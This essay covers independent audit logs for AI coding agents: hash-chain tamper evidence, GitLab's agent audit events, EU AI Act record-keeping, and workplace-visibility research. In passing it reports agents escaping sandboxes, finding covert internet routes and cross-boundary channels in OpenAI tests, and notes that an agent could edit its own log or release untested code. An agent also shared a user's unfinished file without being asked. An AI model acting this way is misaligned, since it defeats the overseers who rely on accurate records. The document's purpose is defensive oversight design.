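The company hoop.dev, which sells software that records agents' sessions, says, "A log the agent can reach is not an audit trail." Accountants have long applied the same rule to people. A cashier may count the money in the till, but somebody else compares the count with the sales. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi valued automatic event logs for the same reason.

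An agent that can edit files can often edit a log stored beside them. *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn't Prove the Change* (Lee, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran on copies of its own training and evaluation infrastructure. Agents found ways out of their sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach), indirect routes to the internet, and ways to communicate across the boundaries between them. OpenAI reports that it has repaired these weaknesses. Because the conditions were deliberately adversarial, the tests are no evidence that an ordinary coding agent would tamper with a log, but they suggest that a company should test whatever separates an agent from its log.

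The rule is useful even if no agent tampers with records. An agent that has misunderstood a job will usually misreport it in the same way. If the coder wrongly concludes that only card payments are charged twice, it will repair only those and report that the fault is fixed. If a check using separate evidence had caught four out of five of the 25 wrong fixes at Jiang and Lysenko's company, five would have remained. A check that used only the agents' accounts might have caught none, because all 25 accounts could have described a successful repair.

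COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises companies to design controls that treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation", because those outputs can sound confident and still be wrong. COSO is a private body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations, and many companies use its framework to design their controls.

Independence is a matter of degree. When an agent releases the payment fix, several parties could record it:

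| Record | Who writes it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the ticket | The agent | It repeats the agent's own mistakes |
| Session log on Nadia's computer | The program that runs the agent | Nadia, or an agent with enough access, can change or delete it |
| Log of a gateway that carries the agent's requests | The gateway | It misses anything that takes another route |
| Log of the release system | The system the agent acted on | It shows the result but little of how the agent got there |
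| Copy in the auditor's storage | The original system, which sends each entry as it occurs | It contains only what the original system recorded |

### The parts of an independent record

A log entry is of little use to an auditor unless it identifies who acted. hoop.dev warns that if every agent uses one account, an auditor can't tell them apart in a recording. Symphony's shared access to Linear has this weakness. It can also be hard to tell agents from people. Coder, whose gateway records traffic between coding agents and language models, notes that Claude Code and Codex put some system instructions in messages labelled as the user's. It warns that the gateway cannot determine with certainty whether a person or an agent initiated a request.

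The second requirement is that infrastructure captures events at a point the agent has to pass through. The record's contents depend on where that point is. A gateway in front of the language model can record prompts and answers. hoop.dev's gateway sits in front of servers and databases, so it records the commands an agent executes but not the prompts or reasoning behind them. A company that wants both the prompts and the commands has to connect two logs.

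Somebody could still alter the log afterwards. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a vendor's page, lists three techniques for exposing this: hash chains, Merkle roots and digital signatures. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each code covers both the new entry and the previous code:

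*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. Suppose entry 1 is the reviewer's answer, entry 2 is Ruth's approval and entry 3 is the release. If someone later changes the time of Ruth's approval, the second code no longer matches its entry. If they recalculate that code, the third code no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

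However, a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every code. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, who can later compare it with the log. To make such comparisons quicker, the system combines the codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code, the Merkle root, remains. With a million entries, about 20 codes are enough to prove that the log contains a particular entry. A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign the root.

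These techniques protect what the system wrote, but they can't show that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If an agent released a change by a route that no log covered, the chain would still look intact.

The log must also last as long as people may have questions about it. Claude Code's local transcripts, for example, may be gone by the time an investigator wants them. Companies can keep files for longer, but they also change suppliers, and Lee (2026) argues in *Governance Is Getting Bundled Too. Your Evidence Shouldn't Be* that the record should survive a change of tools. Lee sells a product that keeps such records, but the point holds for any buyer.

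Finally, a named person has to be answerable. An agent's account can show which software released the payment fix, but only a person like Ruth can answer for allowing it. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is accountable for the outcome.

### What the law and professional guidance require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific legal duty on record-keeping. The European Commission's *Article 12* says that systems the Act classes as high-risk must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logging must be able to capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

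Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The last item refers to Article 14, on human oversight, which requires designers of high-risk systems to let people interpret and override the output and stop the system. For biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for bodies such as the police.

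Neither article applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's summary of the rules, organisations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months.

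Most of the agents discussed here probably fall outside these duties. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a coding agent that repairs a payment service is unlikely to count. An agent that assigns work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits could well count, so a company might have to log that agent but not the ones that write its software.

Article 12 also requires less than supporters of independent records want. It requires automatic logs, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence or require someone other than the operator to hold the logs. A company could comply with the article and keep every log on a server its own engineers control.

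American financial regulators have so far mostly warned about agents rather than written detailed rules for them. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published an annual report on 9 December 2025 that discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, FINRA advises firms to consider restricting agents' access, tracking their actions and defining guardrails. Firms can decide whether to take these steps, but existing rules for brokers still apply when an agent does the work.

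Auditors pay attention to COSO's guidance, though it isn't law either. One of its eight types of AI use, "workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution", covers agents that create tickets. In COSO's example, agents pull figures from the accounts, reconcile them, open and assign follow-up tasks, escalate exceptions and compile the answers for a reviewer. COSO wants companies to control prompts, thresholds and data connections as rigorously as other settings that affect the accounts. It also says accounting systems still need the usual separation of duties.

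COSO sees a role for AI in checking, for instance by comparing the answers of several independent models. That could help a reviewer who has thousands of reconciliations to check, but the models also need separate evidence. If the orchestrating agent leaves an account out of its summary, two different models that read only that summary may both approve it.

EY, the accounting firm, concludes from the guidance that approvals and decision logs have to be built into a system before it goes live, because the system's design determines whether evidence exists. If the system didn't require an approval, an auditor can't recover a record of one later.

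### GitLab's governance view

GitLab is a platform where teams store code, track issues, run tests and release software. Because other companies' agents also work through it, the platform can keep a record that doesn't depend on each agent's own software. GitLab argues that managers used to ask which model writes the best code, and now want to know what an agent is allowed to do and how to prove what it did.

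GitLab announced a set of governance features on 6 October 2026. InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026) describes the 15 October release, which made GitLab's MCP server generally available. The server lets outside agents use GitLab through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. On 20 October, Lee reports, GitLab presented a single governance view for its own Duo agents and for connected sessions of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

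According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the traffic of Duo agents passes through GitLab's AI Gateway, which generates the events recorded for each session. A list shows each session's agent type, project, number of events and start time, and a reader can open a session to inspect its events in order. By default, an event's author is a service account (an account for software), and a separate field names the person who started the session.

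This is close to what hoop.dev recommends, except that when a session uses a person's own access token, that person appears as the author and the separate fields are missing. An auditor who relied on the author field could then mistake an agent's change for Nadia's.

The defaults matter more than the design, because a company that buys the governance view may assume that it has the record:

| Record or control | What happens unless someone changes it |
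|---|---|
| Events from Duo sessions | GitLab doesn't store them until somebody with the owner or security manager role switches storage on |
| Events from a gateway the customer runs | The dashboard records nothing until the customer sets the gateway to forward events |
| Sessions of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | GitLab captures them only after the customer has set this up |
| Prompts, answers and tool content | Some flows, such as one that scans business logic, keep only details such as status, timing, model and tool names |

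An empty list could therefore mean either that no agent ran or that nobody had switched storage on. An auditor would have to find out when storage was on before concluding anything from missing sessions. A company can make this easier by enabling storage for a whole group of projects and locking the setting, so that no single project can turn it off.

Only owners of the top-level group can open the list of sessions, so it doesn't restore what the payments manager could see in passing from her queue.

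The next release made both the log and the controls more independent of the agents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GitLab 19.6* that every action an agent takes through the MCP server now produces an audit event recording who did what, to which resource and when. The event also marks the action as an agent's rather than a person's. Previously, teams relied on the logs of whatever agent software each developer used.

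Owners could already forbid particular tools, but they relied on the agent's software to apply the ban, and a badly built or misconfigured program could fail to apply it. GitLab's server now enforces the ban itself and hides forbidden tools from the agent. This control is still in beta and available only to paying customers. On installations that customers run themselves, it also depends on two settings that are off by default.

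The same release added a command that keeps an agent working on a long task until the task is done. The agent can save changes, upload them and open merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) without asking for approval at each step. The log records those steps only after the agent has taken them, so no one can use it to intervene beforehand.

Even a complete session log doesn't prove that a change was sound. In Lee's example, the log shows an agent starting a test, a separate testing system stores the result for one version of the code, and the release system records which version reached customers. Someone still has to confirm that all three records concern the same version. Otherwise, the agent could run its tests at 09:22, edit the file at 09:25 and release an untested version, even though each log was accurate.

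GitLab sells some of the agents that its log covers, so the log's independence is limited too. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* describes a feature that sends events to storage outside GitLab and keeps sending them even if storage in GitLab is switched off. For an outside auditor, that copy is better evidence than the dashboard, provided the company's engineers can't edit it.

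### A print firm that had to account for its work

A British government organisation once made this kind of record a condition of a contract. *Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes a printing company with more than 2,000 staff, which it calls Establishment Printers. The company had taken over the printing at three sites for the government organisation, which the paper calls the Department. The contract required a system that captured data from the shop floor in real time, and monthly audit meetings at which the firm had to use the system's reports to show that it was providing the agreed level of service.

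Bowers and colleagues call the system PF2. Office staff used it to register each job with its customer, deadline and planned series of processes, such as copying and binding. On the shop floor, keypads had keys for workers' names, machines, processes and materials. An operator identified herself and the job when she started a process and again when she finished. She then entered the materials used and any waste.

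They describe PF2 as an example of what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in a 1994 dispute with Terry Winograd over workflow software, called "technologies of accountability". Suchman meant systems that document actions for which people are accountable, in two senses. The first is that people make their actions understandable to those around them as they work, so a printer's colleagues can see and hear what she is doing. The second is that of a bookkeeper's ledger, which records what someone has paid and still owes. PF2 was a ledger, and the Department could use its reports both to see what the firm had done and to demand a justification for the bill.

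Bowers and colleagues add that such a system can change the organisations on both sides. The Department was buying printing it could inspect and document, and the firm had to work in a way that produced the documents.

### The work that PF2 could not record

PF2 was built on the assumption that each job was a series of processes done one after another, that each process had one operator, and that an operator did only one process at a time. The printers worked differently, usually for good reasons.

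- An operator could set a machine to make several thousand copies and meanwhile scan the next jobs into its memory. PF2 would not accept the scanning as a second process. If she carried on as usual, the Department had no record of the labour-intensive part, which the firm particularly wanted to bill.
- Three people might share a large job, with one refilling the paper, one unloading copies and one scanning the next pages. They had to agree whose name to enter, and the other two could appear idle.
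- When a colleague kept a machine running over lunch, he had to register the work under the first operator's name. According to the record, she never took a break.
- Staff often began urgent or regular jobs before the order form arrived. Without a job number they couldn't enter anything, so the firm risked charging for work that its own record said nobody had done.

The workers coordinated much of their work without using a keypad. The printers could tell from a machine's sound when its paper was running low, and they went to help. At one northern site, a large window separated the shop floor from the counter where a worker called Mary served customers. If the shop floor was busy and the counter quiet, her colleagues could pass her a job with a look and a nod.

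Entering jobs on the keypads also took time. A job with several unusual materials could take several minutes to enter, and an operator might handle tens of jobs a day. Recording a job of two copies took about as long as recording one of twenty thousand, so the burden was heaviest on small jobs. Customers at the counter had to wait while staff entered the details.

### Two ways of satisfying the contract

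The London site tried to record the work as it happened, using features of PF2 that got round some of its rules. One of these, "gang job", let staff enter a single total for a group of jobs, which PF2 divided equally among them. If one job had taken two copies and another 200, each would appear as 101. A job on white paper could be recorded as using 0.09 sheets of blue. The site therefore used the feature only for very similar jobs.

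Another feature, "labour charge", let an operator record a second process while the first was still running, but only after the second had finished, so she had to keep her own note of when she began it. London staff worked overtime every week from the start of the contract. In six months they emptied their in-trays during normal hours only once, after PF2 had been out of action for three days. The study has no comparable site without PF2, so some of the overtime may have come from a heavy workload, but that one occasion suggests that PF2 caused part of it.

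The northern sites stopped using the keypads altogether. Operators wrote what they had done on the docket, a copy of the order that already travelled with each job. At the end of the day or the next morning, one office worker typed the details from all the dockets into PF2. The Department could still get an account of the work and a justification for the charges. But nobody could use PF2 to see what was happening on the shop floor at that moment, even though seeing this was one of the main reasons for collecting data in real time.

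This arrangement was probably more sensible for the printers. It also shows how little an overseer can infer from a tidy report, since entries typed the next morning could look as good at the monthly meeting as entries made on the spot. Bowers and colleagues don't report whether the Department knew or minded.

They see PF2's model of printing as a different way of organising the work, which clashed with the printers' own, rather than as simply wrong. They suggest that PF2 could be a reasonable solution if both parties anticipated the extra work and the firm included the cost in its bid. The study covers one firm, less than a year into its contract, but it describes in detail how a record designed for an outsider can fail when the insiders have to produce it.

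### Which failures automatic logging would remove

PF2 was not an independent record. The contract required it, but the printers entered the data, so the Department depended on the people it was trying to check. A gateway that logs agents' actions removes both this dependence and the work of data entry. Small jobs are then no harder to record than large ones, and there is no reason to put off entries until the evening.

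A trace can also show some of the missing work, such as two tool calls running at the same time or an agent that starts before anyone opens a ticket. In the second case, somebody must later connect the session to a request, or the auditor won't know why the change was made.

The other failures came from PF2's model of the work, and automatic capture does not fix those. GitLab's list of streamed events also reflects a model of the work. Its eleven event types cover the start and end of a session, requests to the language model and its answers, tool calls, and what a user enters or sees. A tool call may approve a change or hand a task to someone else, but the list has no separate type for approving, taking over or refusing a job.

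| What happened in the print rooms | Could it happen with automatic logs of agents? |
|---|---|
| One name stood for the work of three people | Yes. GitLab's separate field names the person who started the session, even if a colleague later directs it |
| An operator worked under an absent colleague's name | Yes, if an agent uses a person's own access token |
| PF2 divided materials equally between unequal jobs | Yes, if one session serves several tickets and the company divides its cost evenly |
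| A nod passed a job to Mary | Yes, if people agree by telephone who will deal with a problem |

Such errors may be harder to notice than the printers' were. A London operator knew her entry was wrong because she had to choose between two false accounts of her morning. When software fills in a field automatically, no one has to make that choice, and an auditor may trust the entry more because no person typed it.

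*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a similar objection to current logs, which typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. Many serious failures, however, come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as unclear roles, a person's failure to exercise oversight, or a misunderstanding that nobody repairs. The paper argues that ordinary logs are therefore insufficient under Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI share, and it proposes a minimum record of their interaction.

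The practical point is convincing, and the print rooms support it. The legal point is less certain, because Article 12 requires logs of events "relevant for" its three purposes, and regulators may decide that logging system events is enough for many products.

A fuller record of interaction could also bring back the manual record-keeping that automatic logging was supposed to replace. Software can record a tool call automatically, but it can't detect that Owen has taken over from Nadia because she is ill, or that he has read a change and decided to let it wait. If the company adds a form for these events, Owen has to fill it in mainly for an auditor, and he may put it off until Friday afternoon.

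The practice at the northern sites may be easier. Operators there wrote on a docket they already had in hand, because the next operator needed it to find out what to do with the job. A company could likewise attach the record to a step that people can't avoid. If Owen needs access to Nadia's session to continue it, the system can make him the owner when it grants access. If he wants to stop a release, the stop button can save his name and prompt him for a one-line reason, which the agent will need anyway before it tries again.

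## The view that some of the old visibility should not be restored

Some researchers argue that companies should not restore everything overseers used to see, because making work visible also exposes the people who do it and changes how they work. For example, if a stop button saves Owen's name and reason every time he uses it, his manager could count how often he delays a release, compare him with other reviewers and ask him to explain the difference.

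### What people gain and lose by being seen

Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators that matter depend on the setting. As industry changes, people have to infer more from these indicators. A foreman can watch a print worker lift boxes of paper, but a manager who reads that Owen approved 30 changes today has to guess how much thought went into them.

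Work can go unseen in several ways. An employer may treat a domestic worker as a "non-person", noticing the clean room but not the person who cleaned it. Other work, often including articulation work, goes unnoticed because everyone takes it for granted. People also do some work backstage, where they can prepare or make mistakes before an audience sees the result.

Workers can benefit when their work is visible. The print firm wanted to bill for scanning that its system didn't record, and a secretary who keeps a project running is more likely to get a raise if somebody knows about it. But managers can also turn an indicator into a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) mentions a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments, then told her to spend less time with patients.

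### The dispute over The Coordinator

The best-known argument in CSCW about such records concerned The Coordinator, a message system that Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and their colleagues developed in the 1980s. They based it on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a form of action. For example, saying "I'll fix it by Friday" makes a commitment.

To send a message, a person chose its type from a short list, such as a request or a promise, wrote the text, and entered how it related in time to earlier and expected messages. The design was based on a diagram of a "conversation for action", in which each circle was a state of the conversation and each line was a speech act that led to another state. The program tracked deadlines and warned of possible breakdowns. Colleagues could later use the record to hold each other to their promises.

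Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, objected that people often settle what a remark means only as the conversation continues. When Owen asks what happens if a customer cancels, he may be curious, want another test, or be politely refusing to approve the change. Nadia's answer helps decide which. The Coordinator would have made him choose a label before he sent the question.

Her larger objection was that such labels impose discipline. She drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders". Adults classed them as teenagers, but the hotrodders decided for themselves who belonged to their category and how members should behave. Suchman concluded that people can resist control by rejecting a category imposed on them. She also noted that The Coordinator's own designers said it worked best where users were "relatively confident about their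 own position" and power, which she took to mean that the system reproduced the existing order.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather's small business. At first, his grandfather put customers' money in his pocket and used it to pay for supplies. As the business grew, he needed to know how much had come in and gone out, and for what, and the tax authority required more than his memory. A company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers can't rely on people knowing each other to clear up every ambiguity, so its staff need shared, explicit categories to follow what is happening far away.

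Winograd denied that speech act theory was meant to capture everything about a conversation. He compared it to a notation for dance, which doesn't stop anyone from studying a dance in other ways. He also conceded that explicit categories suit some situations better than others, that the people who do the work have to help design them, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters to people.

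Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answered that categories can help people as well as constrain them, and that her concern was who defines them and for whom. People in an organisation have conflicting interests, so there is no single measure of "effective" coordination, and she thought Winograd had presented the managers' interests as everyone's.

Winograd's argument is strongest for regular work among people who don't know each other. He says systems of this kind were much more successful with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Change tickets resemble those orders, and an auditor can't test a year of approvals unless "approved" means the same thing on every ticket.

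Suchman's argument is strongest for open-ended work, and where the people who choose the categories don't have to use them. The laboratory and the print rooms both fit her account. The bookkeeping analogy works less well for conversation than for money, because two clerks can check the amount of a payment but may never agree on whether Owen's question was a request.

Neither offered much measured evidence. Suchman worked from the designers' writings and acknowledged that she had not studied the system in use, while Winograd relied on experience with products that he and his colleagues had a stake in.

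### A curtain around a production line

Better evidence about how observation affects output comes from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), a study of a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 employees. The factory's managers had made the work as visible as they could. They could see across the whole factory floor, the colour of a worker's hat showed her role, and a whiteboard at the end of each line showed its hourly output.

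Bernstein first placed three students on the lines as ordinary operators for a month. Only three managers at the factory knew who they were. The operators soon taught the students to follow the slow, posted rules when a manager was near and to use faster methods the rest of the time. For example, the rules required operators to put each bar-code label and cover on a board separately. Operators instead prepared the labelled covers in batches, which one student thought made the labelling at least four times as fast.

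The whiteboard was unreliable too. One student noticed that the worker who filled it in wrote 240 every hour without checking the real count on the screen. The worker explained that managers would come over to complain if the figure missed the target. The line usually made up any shortfall by the end of the day.

For the experiment, Bernstein randomly chose two of about 16 lines. Each ran a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four "line-shifts" with 28 others. An operator had said it would be nice to have curtains all around the line, so he had curtains put up around the two lines for five months. The factory's computers counted how many defect-free devices each line made per hour.

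| Group | Average before the curtains | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 line-shifts with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| 28 line-shifts without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained lines therefore gained 24.9 devices an hour relative to the others, or about 11.5 per cent of their earlier output. Bernstein puts the improvement at "as much as 10–15 percent". His hour-by-hour estimates, which allow for lasting differences between lines, are smaller: about 14.5 devices an hour, or just under 7 per cent.

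Operators credited three changes about equally. They could adjust the line when something went wrong, try out ideas before having to defend them, and work with fewer interruptions and less need to hide what they were doing. For example, the computers displayed error messages in English, which most operators couldn't read. Behind the curtain, they copied down the messages, had them translated and posted the translations beside the screens. They could then deal with simple faults without waiting for an engineer.

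The random choice of lines and the five-month comparison make it fairly convincing that the curtains raised output in this factory. Extra attention from researchers probably doesn't explain the increase, since the night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. But only two lines had curtains, and Bernstein could not take them down to see whether output fell again, because the factory was in its busiest season and then changed its products. He names the single site as the study's largest limitation. Chinese norms against correcting others in public may also have strengthened the effect. The study tested privacy for a group, and Bernstein cites another study in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague could see them.

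The managers also kept much of their oversight. They could still see each line's output and quality on the computer system and walk through the curtain whenever they liked, and the line leader intended to call them in for serious problems. The experiment therefore supports watching people's methods less closely when a company can measure their results well, but it doesn't support hiding those results. A phone factory can count good devices every hour, while a software company may not know for weeks whether Owen's review was any good.

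The operators themselves wanted an accurate record. They left the whiteboard with its smoothed figures outside the curtain and put the real count on monitors inside, where they used it to decide when the line needed help.

### When the worker is an agent

The reasons Bernstein's operators had for working behind a curtain don't apply to an agent. An agent has no colleague to embarrass by improving on his method, so a company can log every command the agent runs without much of the harm Bernstein found when operators were watched.

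However, the same log also records people. If message capture is on, it contains Nadia's instructions to the agents, including the badly worded ones, and every correction she made. GitLab's events include what a user enters and sees. The time stamps that show an agent spent 45 seconds on a review can also show that Owen did.

If the company starts ranking reviewers by how long they take, Owen can leave each change open for ten minutes before approving it. The log will then show longer reviews but be a less reliable record of the second check. Employees in one of Grudin's examples did much the same when they wrote programs to change the dates on their files.

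In research on management, Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* later found that the object of observation had shifted from an organisation's results to the detailed activities of individuals, and that technology increasingly observes people rather than the other way round. Some companies now also collect such details to train AI agents. HR Grapevine's *Meta to track employee clicks & keystrokes for AI agent training* (2026) describes software that records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and takes periodic screenshots.

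Workers already choose whom to tell about their use of AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes people who hide it from managers or clients but discuss it openly with colleagues, much as the factory operators did with their shortcuts. One early-years educator deletes dashes from AI-written observations because they think the dashes would reveal the use of AI. These accounts can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a log of workers' sessions with agents would record things that some of them now try to hide.

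People also hide things from the agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their chats and documents. It summarised discussions, filed bugs without being asked, and could read anything the team gave it access to. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

One user mentioned being excited to show colleagues a poster, which was unfinished but stored in the team's folder. The agent immediately posted the link. It had permission to open the file but didn't recognize that the user wasn't ready to share it. Teams could stop the agent from reading a message, document or bug by tagging it "#NoAgent". Some people moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels the agent couldn't see.

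Such side channels protect people but weaken the record. If Nadia and Owen move their frank discussion of the payment fault to a private chat, an overseer may find only the polite version on the ticket. A company may therefore learn more of the reasons for a decision if it leaves some conversations unrecorded and asks for a short written decision at the end.

### When people work under the agent

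The effects on people may be greater when software also assigns or directs their work. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people about AI systems at work. For five of them, the system acted as a kind of manager. Two of the five worked for a chain that used automated scheduling, and the others worked in recruiting, marketing and supply-chain analysis.

Workers had to explain themselves when they deviated from the system's output, but rarely when they followed it. The recruiting director said that after the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." At the chain, somebody came in to check whether the staff were following the schedule.

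Before the system, staff could ask a manager about an assignment, negotiate an exception or learn how things were done. With it, they had fewer reasons and chances to talk. One of the chain's workers missed this contact with managers and colleagues. He also wondered why one person always got the same station, and whether the system had judged that person to be faster. To find out, he needed to see the pattern of assignments over several weeks, as an analyst with the event log could, because an explanation of a single shift would not have shown it.

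So these workers wanted to see more in some respects. They were visible to the system and to whoever checked their compliance, but could not see how the system distributed the work. Giving them the assignment history and access to a person with authority to change assignments would help with both the unexplained pattern and the lost negotiations.

The study is small and relies on workers' memories of how things were before. The systems were mainly schedulers and decision aids rather than agents built on language models. Still, an orchestrator that assigns reviews could produce the same problem. If it gives Owen every difficult refund case, a log will show that he is slow, and he will need somewhere to explain why.

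### The case for monitoring people anyway

Defenders of monitoring can point out that many of these burdens fall on people who have power over others. If Owen can approve a change to a payment service, customers who are charged twice need somebody to be able to find out later that he approved it, and when, whether or not he enjoys being observed. Feeling distrusted would not have excused Winograd's grandfather from keeping accounts.

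Privacy advocates accept part of this. EPIC's *Worker Privacy* acknowledges that employers may have an interest in some monitoring to deal with security risks, prevent harassment and ensure acceptable performance, but warns that surveillance can damage morale, dignity and autonomy. Coworkers have interests too. The supply-chain analyst interviewed by Lee and colleagues complained that when someone ignores the system's plan, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

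A broader defence, which the Prindle Institute (2026) raises as a possibility in an article on the ethics of monitoring, is that employers should be free to run their businesses as they see fit. This would permit almost any surveillance, including checks on the tone and content of calls and emails, which the article says 55 per cent of US firms carry out. Employers also cannot assume that such monitoring is worth the money. Scientific American reports a lack of evidence for its benefits, though it expects the worldwide market to exceed $4 billion in 2026.

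The argument from accountability is much better, but it covers fewer records. It justifies a permanent record of who approved a release, issued a refund or gave an agent access to customers' data, but not a manager's count of how often Nadia rephrased an instruction. How an employer introduces monitoring also matters. According to Fortune (2026), many employers use such tools openly and have employee boards review them, while others rank and score staff in ways they can't see.

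Defenders reasonably object to this division because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An instruction that Nadia typed carelessly at 09:10 may have caused a wrong release at 09:30, and an investigator who has only Ruth's approval will never find it. The company could therefore keep the conversations for a limited time, open them only to investigate a particular incident, and forbid managers to use them in performance reviews. Nadia would have more reason to trust that promise if she could see who had opened her conversations and for which incident.

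## Can a log show who decided what, and why?

Suppose a customer complains months after the payment fault, and an investigator has full access to the trace, the agents' messages and Nadia's conversations with them. A ticket would have contained the owner's name, Ruth's approval and a two-sentence reason. On current evidence, a complete log can supply most of what happened and some of the reasons, which is less than people who want to replace tickets with traces expect. It will contain an owner and an approval only if somebody assigned the owner, somebody gave the approval, and a system recorded both.

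### Public designs describe actions better than authority

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public sources about AI agents. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One person coded whether each source described functions on a list, such as a trace or a way to undo an action.

The coder marked a function as present only if the source gave explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the function did. The coder used "partial" when a mechanism appeared but its role in oversight was unclear. A pause counted as a checkpoint only if it clearly came before an action with consequences. A second call to the same model didn't automatically count as an independent check, and retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery.

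| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checker | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

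(Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged the function not applicable to one source.) Only one source clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general design for contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent.

Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority behind it and to a procedure through which people can question it and change the result. For the payment repair, accountability evidence would include who allowed the release, which rule they allowed it under, and who could order a refund if it went wrong. The customer who complains has the greatest need for this evidence, but she can't open even the trace.

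The distinction is more useful than the counts. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that describe agents' machinery in detail and required each to show at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, which partly explains the high count for tools. No second coder checked their judgments. Researchers writing about what agents can do also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. The review therefore doesn't show how many companies lack approvals. But a team that builds its agents from public designs will find far more help with recording actions than with deciding who may permit them.

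### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

A complete log might still let the investigator work out which decision caused the harm. Researchers call this failure attribution. They give a person or a model the log of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible and at which step.

The work began with Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents answered questions using tools such as a web browser. Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ₍ₜ₎ be the run as it would have gone if the agent had acted correctly at step *t*. The decisive step is then the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

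*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ₍ₜ₎) = 0 }

The experts judged this from the logs, without rerunning the systems. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results on the same dataset, Who&When, have since improved a great deal. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how a mistake spreads from one agent to the next, then ask a model whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) work backwards from the final result along the hand-offs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant steps before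 another method attributes the failure, and reports the highest step accuracy of the three.

Other researchers have built harder or fuller tests. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each agent received as well as what it produced. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected much longer runs, with a median of 48 steps after the original mistake.

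| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184, averaging 22 steps | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | The same 184 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | The same 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
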